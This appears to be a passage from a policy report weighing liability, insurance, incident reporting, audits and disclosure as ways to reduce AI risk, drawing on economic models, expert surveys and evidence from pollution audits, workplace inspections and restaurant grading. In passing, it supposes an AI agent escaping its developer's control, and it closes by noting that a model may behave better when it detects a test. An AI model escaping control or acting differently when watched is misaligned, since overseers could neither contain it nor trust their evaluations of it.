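| Pays in full half the time | $3.75 million | No |
| Always pays, but has only $200 million | $3 million | No |
| Pays half the time and has only $200 million | $1.5 million | No |

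A firm that can afford the full $500 million will build the mitigation if it expects to pay at least two-thirds of the time. One way transparency can lead the firm to build it is by raising the chance of payment. If better logs and incident records let more victims prove their cases, and that chance rises from 50% to 70%, the firm will decide to build the mitigation. The same records would not sway the firm with $200 million, which would not build it even if it lost every case.

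Courts could instead raise the damages. If a firm pays only half the time, doubling its damages to $1 billion restores the full saving of $7.5 million, provided the firm has $1 billion. A larger judgment would not change the incentive for the firm with $200 million, which could not pay even the original $500 million.

A fine at SB 53's maximum of $1 million has a much smaller effect. If the state imposed the fine after an accident, the mitigation would save the firm 1.5% of $1 million, or $15,000 a year. But the fine is for broken promises, not accidents. If the developer has promised this mitigation and the state fines it once a year for leaving it out, the developer still comes out $4 million a year ahead. A firm that pays damages half the time has $3.75 million at stake, and the fine raises that to $4.75 million, just short of the price of the mitigation. The $3 million maximum for later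 violations in New York and Illinois would bring the total to $6.75 million, more than the mitigation costs. But a developer can avoid all of these fines by never promising the mitigation.

An authority could close that gap by requiring the mitigation and fining any firm without it $6 million a year. This would work even on the firm with $200 million, because the fine is far smaller than the harm. But the authority would need to know that the mitigation is worth its cost, and for some firms it may not be. If a second firm's system could cause only $200 million of harm, the same mitigation would prevent $3 million of expected harm a year at a cost of $5 million.

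In Shavell's model, combining regulation with liability is usually best. The authority sets a somewhat lower standard than it would if it relied on regulation alone, and the threat of liability pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed that standard. But if firms are so unlikely to pay damages that liability adds nothing, regulation alone works as well. This is probably the case for the largest AI disasters.

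### When no effective mitigation exists

Now suppose nobody knows a technical way to reduce the 2% risk. Full liability still costs the firm an average of $10 million a year. If the product earns $8 million a year before damages, the firm withdraws it. If it earns $30 million, the firm keeps selling it and pays damages if an accident happens. The victims receive money, but the chance of an accident is still 2% a year. The firm could also sell to half as many customers, which might halve the risk along with the revenue.

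Liability can therefore only reduce how much people use a system, as an order to switch it off does, so it is not even a partial substitute for the missing mitigation. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would deploy less of the AI that engineers cannot yet make safe, so strong liability would not allow society to deploy more of it.

Even this effect depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have taken. Shavell points out that courts mostly judge how carefully someone carried out an activity, and seldom how much of it they did. If no precaution exists, a firm can hardly be negligent for omitting one, so the product that earns $8 million may stay on sale even though it causes $10 million of expected harm. Negligence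 liability may therefore have the least effect on risks with the fewest technical mitigations.

When a mitigation exists, negligence can give firms a stronger incentive to install it than strict liability does, because a firm that installs it escapes liability altogether. In the earlier example, a firm that always had to pay when liable would build the mitigation under strict liability only if it had assets of at least about $333 million. Under negligence, $250 million would be enough if the court knew about the mitigation and expected firms to use it.

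Liability may still help in the long run by rewarding research. The firm that pays $10 million a year on average would save $7.5 million if someone invented the mitigation, so it has a reason to look for it. Strict liability encourages this research more reliably than negligence does, because courts struggle to judge how much research a careful firm would have done. Trout argues that developers will underinvest in safety research anyway, since they bear the cost up front and their competitors can use much of what they learn.

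Withdrawing a product can also do harm, because the firm's profit may be only part of the product's value. If the product that earns $8 million also benefits its users by $20 million, withdrawing it does more harm than good. Mistakes by courts make this worse. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage innovation whose benefits go mostly to others. They propose that the state set safety standards in advance and let compliance reduce a firm's penalties, or sometimes rule out liability entirely. For AI, this works only if meeting the standard makes systems safer. A company that escaped liability by filing the right documents would have less reason to be careful than before.

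### When silence counts as bad news

Transparency might also work through the market, without a court or a regulator. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, firms will voluntarily reveal even unflattering facts.

In a simple example, ten vendors sell hospitals programs that read X-rays, with error rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. If none of them publishes its rate, hospitals will assume the average, 5.5%. The five vendors with rates of 5% or less then gain by publishing theirs. Hospitals now know that the silent vendors average 8%, so those with rates of 6% and 7% publish too. This continues until only the worst vendor is silent, and hospitals can infer that it is the worst. If the theory held for AI, there would be little need for laws requiring disclosure.

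Vendors with low error rates have an incentive to publish them only if hospitals can check the figures. If a vendor with a 10% error rate can claim 1% without being found out, hospitals will discount every claim, and a vendor whose rate is in fact 1% gains nothing by publishing. Outside audits and penalties for false statements can restore some of the incentive by making claims more credible. They help less if each vendor chooses its own test, because a 2% error rate on easy X-rays may be worse than 4% on hard ones.

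Vendors must also know their own error rates for their silence to imply bad results. If some have never tested their product, a vendor with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Developers of general-purpose models can similarly claim not to know about dangerous capabilities, which are difficult to measure even for a company that tries.

The buyer also has to care about the risk. Shavell notes that when customers fully understand a product's dangers, they pay less for riskier products, which gives the firm the right incentive even without liability. Trout expects the market to do more about accidents that hurt customers than about those that hurt other people. In the welfare example, the office is the customer, but the claimant is the person hurt. The office might prefer software that flags too many people to software that misses fraud, so publishing both error rates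 could help the vendor that wrongly flags more claimants win the contract.

### Reasons not to look

Penalties can also make a developer less willing to learn about its own failures. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million a year searching its records for near misses and expects to find three. Fixing the underlying faults would save it $4 million in future damages, so the search would gain it $3 million a year. If the authority then fines it $2 million for each near miss it reports, searching would instead lose it $3 million. The developer can avoid the loss by hiding what it finds or not searching.

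Heavy fines for hiding incidents address only part of the problem, because they do not penalize a company that never looked for incidents. SB 53 has this weakness, since its reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. However, its fines apply to the failure to report an incident, not to the incident itself, so a developer that already knows about an incident has less reason to conceal it.

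Protected reporting promises lenient treatment to those who come forward. The best-known example is the scheme NASA has run for the American aviation regulator since 1976. NASA removes names from reports, and a pilot who files one within ten days of unintentionally breaking a rule generally avoids a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

In the example, removing the $2 million fines makes the search worth $3 million again. But the protection would go too far if reporting an incident also shielded the developer from victims' lawsuits. The developer would then be less likely to have to pay for harm, which, as the table above shows, weakens its incentive to adopt the mitigation. Near misses mostly avoid this conflict because they have no victims. A sensible arrangement would protect prompt reports of near misses, punish concealment, and leave people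 who suffer harm free to sue.

Protecting companies that report incidents does not by itself make them look for incidents, since the search may cost more than it saves. An authority could therefore require companies to monitor their systems, or send auditors to examine their records. Protecting whistleblowers helps expose incidents that employees have noticed but managers would prefer to ignore.

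### Punitive damages for uninsurable disasters

Liability still does not work for a disaster so large that no firm or insurer could pay for it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophic scenarios, where compensation would not be feasible. He proposes making developers pay for this risk before a disaster happens, by having courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that come from the same kind of failure.

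Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $10 million of damage before someone stops it. A court finds that deploying the agent also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that disaster was $100 million, so the developer pays $110 million in total. A developer that expected such judgments would have a reason to reduce the risk of the disaster as well as the risk of the smaller accident.

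The proposal would require changes to American law. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's argument, current law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Weil would apply strict liability instead. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite, which is already subject to strict liability because it is dangerous even when done carefully. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that he would also require liability insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurance matters because punitive damages add no deterrence if a firm cannot pay them.

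The court's estimate is a weak point because nobody has data on the chance of an unprecedented disaster. If one expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages in the example could be $1 billion or $10 million. Errors of that size would create the unpredictability that worries Schwartzstein and Shleifer. But current law in effect sets the figure at zero, which is probably a worse estimate if the risk is real.

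Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making the disaster less likely. If an agent only got better at avoiding minor, visible damage, there would be fewer lawsuits, and society would lose its warnings. Weil acknowledged this problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposed that punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a developer pays most for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also make the disaster less likely. This is sensible, but the court would have to estimate another quantity. It also does not help if the disaster comes without smaller accidents first.

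Other critics accept a role for liability but think Weil gives it too much weight. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have meaningful rules. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks for other people. Shavell's model partly supports both sides. Liability makes use of what developers know about their own systems, but it is weakest for harms that no one could pay for, a weakness that Weil's punitive damages are meant to repair.

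### Insurance

Insurance could help when a firm has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If the law requires the firm with $200 million to insure against the full $500 million of harm it might cause, a fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs, is $10 million a year without the mitigation and $2.5 million with it. The firm now saves $7.5 million in premiums by spending $5 million, so it builds the mitigation.

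This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has adopted the mitigation. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the firm has no reason to spend money on the mitigation, and insurance may make it less careful because someone else will pay for the harm. Shavell observed that insurers can verify a physical safety device more easily than judge how well a company trains its staff. An AI insurer could check that a filter is running, but would find it harder to tell whether safety training had changed how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations. Insurance also doesn't solve the problem of victims who cannot prove their case. If the firm would have to pay only half the time, the mitigation lowers a fair premium by only $3.75 million.

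Without a legal requirement, the firm would probably not buy full cover. It would pay $10 million a year to avoid an average loss of $4 million, because most of the premium would cover harm that the firm could not have paid for anyway.

Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, preferably one that they own jointly. Developers could not meet the requirement by setting up their own insurance subsidiaries. He thinks the main benefit for rich developers would be to correct overconfidence and counter the pressure to race, since an insurer with its own money at stake may be less optimistic about the risk than a company's founders. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research. He also reports the case against relying on insurers, who have sometimes set premiums too low to win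 customers, or encouraged box-checking that protects a company from liability without improving safety.

The size of the insurance market sets another limit. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. It considers larger ones, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, nearly uninsurable, and expects insurers to keep struggling to price criminal misuse of AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that insurers traditionally look for, including a loss that happens by chance, a probability they can assess and a limit on the size of the loss. An ordinary software error may meet all of these, but a disaster caused by a frontier model has no past claims from which to calculate a premium and no obvious maximum loss.

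In practice, insurers have been pulling back from covering AI risks. Trout found that existing policies probably covered most small AI accidents in 2025, but almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks more generally. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposed four policy measures to build up the market, arguing that good insurance would speed up AI adoption. In October, Anthropic warned potential shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the available insurance. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the company's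 insurance had also not fully covered its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

A company remains liable for harms that its insurance excludes. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars would have to pay for them from its own funds, which may make it more careful than an insured developer. A small developer without cover, like the firm with $200 million, can lose only its own assets, and the people it harms would go largely uncompensated.

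## What experts and practitioners say works

Lawmakers can learn from theory how an audit or the threat of a lawsuit might reduce risk, but not which measures to choose. Researchers have therefore asked experts who study AI risks, and practitioners who work on safety or fairness inside companies, what works.

### A survey of 27 measures

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to judge 27 measures that developers of the largest general-purpose models could take. They contacted 303 people, found through academic papers, colleagues' recommendations and their own professional networks, and a quarter replied. About 40% of respondents worked at universities and another 40% at non-profits, but only six people worked in industry.

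The experts considered four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as digital infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and harmful bias. For each risk, they rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce it. They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. The researchers told them to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

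For each measure, the table shows the share of experts who agreed, strongly or somewhat, and the share who included it in their ten. The last six rows are technical mitigations. Adversarial robustness means making a model withstand inputs designed to mislead it, and unlearning means removing specific knowledge from a model after training.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias | Chosen in top ten |
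|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 53% |
| Whistleblower protections | 72% | 66% | 75% | 70% | 54% |
| Input and output filtering | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% | 42% |
| Advanced information security | 63% | 49% | 66% | 36% | 41% |
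| Adversarial robustness | 64% | 45% | 68% | 54% | 33% |
| Curation of training data | 51% | 41% | 71% | 66% | 33% |
| Harmlessness training | 37% | 37% | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Unlearning | 37% | 16% | 50% | 26% | 9% |

Uuk and colleagues single out the first three measures because each had over 60% agreement in all four areas and appeared in over 40% of the chosen combinations. Whistleblower protections and outside reviews of how a company tests its models also met both conditions. In the combinations, incident reports received one more vote than whistleblower protections, which received one more than risk assessments. The exact order therefore means little, but the experts clearly favoured measures that reveal or check what a developer is doing.

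Many experts compared incident reporting to successful schemes in industries such as aviation, and several wanted it to include near misses. They valued auditors as unbiased outsiders but noted that auditors lack standard methods for evaluating models. Several said a risk assessment's value depends on who does it, because a company's own staff may favour deployment.

Filtering was the technical mitigation that experts chose most often, and it ranked ninth among all measures. This low ranking partly reflects how weak the technical options were in 2024. Experts described unlearning as immature and worried that a model could relearn what had been removed. Harmlessness training may have scored low because the leading models already had it, so experts may have been judging the benefit of adding more.

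An expert who rates audits highly may be assuming that the developer will respond to the findings with better filters or more safety training. In that case, the audit would complement technical mitigations rather than replace them.

### Agreement and effectiveness

The share of experts who agree that a measure works does not show how much harm it would prevent. Suppose every expert believes that incident reports would remove 10% of a risk, while half believe that a new filter would remove 60% of it and the other half believe the filter would do nothing. Incident reports would get 100% agreement and the filter only 50%, but the filter's expected benefit, averaged over the experts, would be 30%, three times that of incident reports.

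Experts who followed the instruction to assume good implementation also had to set aside much of what critics of oversight dispute. Critics doubt that regulators will have enough expertise, or that companies will do more than file the right documents. A developer can comply with SB 53 by promising little, for example, but these experts would have ignored that possibility. Their ratings are therefore closer to a judgement of how well these measures could work than a prediction of how well they will work.

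All 76 experts rated all four areas, but only eight specialised in critical infrastructure, so the 91% for incident reports in critical sectors comes mostly from people in other fields. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that academics and non-profit staff may worry more about AI than people in industry do. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation.

The question about combinations comes closest to testing substitution. If the experts had picked ten measures at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the combinations. Audits appeared far more often than that, filtering slightly more often and adversarial robustness slightly less often. But the experts were choosing measures to use together, so their choices don't show whether they would accept audits without filters. To test whether audits could be a full substitute, the researchers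 would have had to ask how much risk would remain if a developer had audits and no filters.

The written answers suggest that most experts would have rejected that arrangement. Several warned against relying too heavily on particular technical fixes, but the experts collectively called for a broader mix of technical, organisational and regulatory measures, combined with independent oversight. This is consistent with treating audits and incident reports as complements to technical mitigations or partial substitutes for them.

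### Other expert surveys

Earlier and later surveys asked different questions, so they do not directly confirm or revise the ranking. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023) collected 51 experts' views on 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. An expert can think a company should do something without believing it would reduce risk very much.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) examines one of the 27 measures in more detail. A threshold is a level of risk or capability that triggers a response, such as extra safeguards or a halt to development. In the earlier survey by Uuk and colleagues, between 51% and 78% of experts, depending on the area of risk, agreed that thresholds set by a third party would be effective. The 166 experts in the later survey generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone,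 whereas SB 53 leaves the choice to each developer. However, the experts disagreed about how to set thresholds, how many there should be and what role the computing power used in training should play.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) offer more recent evidence on mitigation as a whole in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

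The average estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments added no further AI-specific mitigations. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, it was above 5% for all 24 and still above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

These experts expected mitigation to help but still leave a large risk. The fall from 18 risks to five does not show how much it would help, because a risk that dropped from 10.5% to 9.5% would also have fallen below the threshold. The estimates are for the mitigations as a package, so they don't show the separate effects of engineering and oversight. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as averages of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

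One panel considered developers and governance bodies most responsible for reducing the risks, and users and the public most vulnerable to them. Liability is meant to correct this mismatch.

### What practitioners report

People who work inside companies can describe what happens when somebody raises a concern shortly before a launch. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of such people, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on issues such as fairness, privacy, explainability and safety. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants each, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops; some used more than one method. Only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well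 but are also part of it.

The studies describe progress since about 2022. Before then, many practitioners had never tested a system for bias, and those who did were often reacting to a public incident or acting on their own initiative. More recent studies describe regular testing procedures, specialised jobs and, at some companies, documentation targets that count towards an employee's performance review.

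Deng and colleagues found that regulation helps practitioners win investment in their work. Staff who cannot persuade managers on ethical grounds can argue that the company needs the work to sell in a regulated market. The argument works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. It can also work before a law takes effect, because the prospect of scrutiny leads companies to write internal policies, create jobs and set aside money. This supports the view that accountability can complement technical mitigation by causing companies to build it.

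The evidence for this effect is suggestive but fairly narrow. The passage on regulation as a motive for investment cites 11 of the 161 studies, while more than 120 mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. A few studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. They found that regulation had led companies to formally require fairness testing, but the companies rarely provided the support or expert staff to do it, and the testing remained improvised.

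Reviews and documentation can become box-ticking when teams lack time and money. Product teams often set the deadlines, which leaves time only for superficial checks. Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were becoming bureaucratic exercises, and in other studies documentation had become just a compliance task. Deng and colleagues compare this with the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on American discrimination law. She found that employers created procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where the underlying practices stayed the same. If courts treat AI paperwork similarly, a company could use it to reduce its liability without reducing the risk from its AI systems.

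Practitioners also often lack the power to delay or stop a launch. Many studies report that managers push back when responsible AI work would cost money or postpone a release. Some companies have boards that review their AI systems, but these are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. If a board can only advise, the company may release a product even after the board correctly identifies it as dangerous.

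Even a well-funded team may not understand its results. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Publishing those figures could leave outsiders with a worse understanding of the risk.

Most of this research concerns predictive systems, such as software that scores loan or benefit applications, so regulators can learn little from it about the companies that SB 53 covers. Deng and colleagues call for studies of frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose pace and high stakes may create different pressures. The survey by Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, covers only the largest general-purpose models.

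### What self-reports can establish

A manager at the company that sells the welfare office its fraud software might tell an interviewer that she got money for fairness testing because of the EU AI Act. Her account is good evidence of the argument she used and how her superiors responded, but weaker evidence of whether they would have funded the testing anyway, perhaps because a customer had asked for it. She cannot know whether the software now flags fewer honest families unless someone has followed up the flagged claims.

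Self-reports are also useful for finding obstacles that a regulator would not see in a company's official documents, such as a review board that nobody has to obey. But these accounts need checking too, because staff who do responsible AI work have an interest in larger budgets and more authority. Agreement between studies is only limited evidence, because so many of them interview similar people, mostly in the United States and Europe.

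Practitioners can also judge which procedures are workable. In *Investigating accountability for Artificial Intelligence through risk governance*, Hohma, Boch and colleagues used two workshops to identify five qualities that practitioners wanted in a method for managing AI risk, including balance and transparency. A regulator could use such a list to avoid rules that companies cannot follow. The regulator would still need outcome data to find out whether methods with those qualities prevent more harm.

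Researchers could use the EU's delay of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to test the claim that expected regulation drives investment. If the claim is right, companies that were preparing for those duties may have cut or postponed spending after the delay, compared with similar companies that the Act does not cover. Researchers could look for such changes in budgets and staffing records, then use error rates to see whether the spending had made the systems safer.

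## Trials and natural experiments from other industries

Showing what a company would have done without a rule requires a comparison group of similar companies that the rule did not reach. Expert ratings and managers' recollections cannot replace that comparison. In a randomised trial, researchers use a lottery to decide which companies come under the rule, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the rule. In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control, such as a regulator's own lottery or a cutoff for fines, creates roughly comparable groups.

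AI laws offer few such comparisons so far. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and it covers every large developer at once. There are too few of these developers to split into two groups. Regulators have audited, inspected and publicly graded thousands of factories and restaurants for decades, so the strongest causal evidence on accountability comes from industries like these.

### Auditors in Gujarat

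Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they hire and pay themselves. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

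*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers used a lottery to put about half of 473 plants into a reformed system for two years, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures closely matched the engineers'.

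The engineers also repeated the auditors' readings at a sample of those remaining plants. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

| Share of particulate readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | According to auditors | According to engineers |
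|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings from the ordinary auditors falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

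Pollution also fell at the reformed plants, where average readings about six months after the last audits were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

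However, the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to how the regulator punished violations. Plants polluting at less than 1.5 times the limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

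The trial tested the reform as a package, so it cannot show which part mattered most. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but all the assigned auditors became eligible at once, so there was no randomised comparison. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. The effect might have faded after two years if the engineers had begun to collude with the auditors. By a tentative estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

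### Inspections and press releases

A government inspector does not depend on the company for work, so inspections avoid the conflict of interest that the Gujarat reform had to correct. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the safety regulator had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, employment or a firm's chance of survival.

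A larger federal study found a weaker effect at first. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, it covered 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces. Being picked for inspection led to 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work over about four years. The result was not quite statistically significant, since chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the time. For workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the estimate was 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection.

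The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), put the effect at 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% reduction. The longer period may explain part of the difference from the earlier estimate, which also did not adjust for the 24% of comparison workplaces that inspectors later visited. An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, so each injury avoided cost it roughly $1,400 on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the lower one. Johnson and colleagues calculated that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

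Publicity can extend an inspection's effect to workplaces that were not inspected. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace regulator, began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever it imposed a penalty above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. Workplaces with penalties just above the cutoff were much like those with penalties just below it, except that OSHA issued press releases only about the first group. The study could therefore compare what happened afterwards at workplaces near each group in the same industry.

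Those neighbours had 73% fewer violations if they were within five kilometres of a workplace that OSHA had named. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. An earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), also found a 73% fall but equated it to "at least 40" inspections. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the method of calculation, though by either estimate one press release achieved as much as dozens of inspections.

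The improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions. Johnson argues that workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions, so employers acted early to avoid the dispute. A sceptic quoted in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* doubted that the effect would last and pointed out that an employer with a hundred minor violations might never appear in a press release. The policy also depended on inspections, because each press release announced what a government inspector had found.

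### Disclosure without a check

In January 1998, after a television report on dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than one with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California and to admissions for other digestive disorders. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading, and scholars treated Los Angeles as the model of successful disclosure.

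The finding on illness has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a severe salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began. Admissions fell across the region as the outbreak faded. The original method detected nearly the same "effect" in southern counties that had not introduced grades. When the paper also allowed foodborne and other digestive illnesses to follow separate trends in the comparison areas, the effect of grading almost disappeared.

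Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They reported that admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California, where restaurants might have responded to the Los Angeles rules. This is possible, but admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994, so the outbreak seems the better explanation.

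Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital figures to rule out the possibility that inspectors had simply become more generous, which can no longer be ruled out that way. Other evidence suggests that diners use such information if they see it while choosing. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert reduced them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert.

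The Toxics Release Inventory is a harder case because the companies supply the figures themselves. Since 1987, American manufacturing plants have had to report their toxic releases each year to a public database. Reported releases fell sharply, and many people credited the publicity. But *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with government air monitor readings and found that the large reported drops did not always match them. Bui studied petroleum refineries and concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but was not its only cause. The data can also make pollution look worse than it is. ProPublica described how its reporters used self-reported figures to investigate a supposed hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that the story was untrue.

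Publishing accurate figures can also do harm. A 2003 study by Dranove and colleagues, cited by Ho and colleagues, concluded that report cards on heart surgery had made society worse off because providers responded by avoiding sicker patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 routine patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very ill ones, of whom 10% die. The surgeon's overall death rate is 2.8%. Turning away the very ill patients would cut it to 1% without making the surgeon any more skilful. A company selling X-ray software could similarly raise its reported accuracy by having the program return no result for difficult images.

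Some American states go beyond disclosure and require plants to plan how they will reduce toxic pollution, but let the plants choose their own goals and methods. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) found that toxic releases fell more at plants in states with such rules than at plants elsewhere. This is encouraging for SB 53, which also makes companies write their own plans. But the evidence comes from the Inventory's self-reported figures, and the states chose whether to adopt the rules. The comparison with AI is also limited because a chemical plant can measure its toxic releases each year, while a developer's safety framework is meant to prevent disasters that may never occur.

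### Whether AI harms can be measured

The evidence that conduct changed is strongest where an outsider could measure the problem. The welfare office's fraud software allows such measurement, as a Gujarat plant does. An inspector could draw 200 flagged claims at random, reinvestigate them and count the families who were wrongly flagged.

The inspector would still have to choose the right measure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American program that selected high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Black patients spend less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been concerned about bias. An audit of how well it predicted spending could have rated it highly. The paper calls much current auditing and documentation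 of AI models "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning that nobody has shown that these practices make the whole system safer.

Catastrophes are the most important outcome for the most capable general models, but nobody can measure how often they happen by waiting for them. Rare outcomes are hard to measure even in food safety. Ho and colleagues had planned to judge a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle by hospital admissions, but found that admissions varied so much by chance that the trial could easily have missed a 20% improvement. AI auditors therefore have to measure substitutes, such as how often an attack gets past a filter. These may mislead, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in use.

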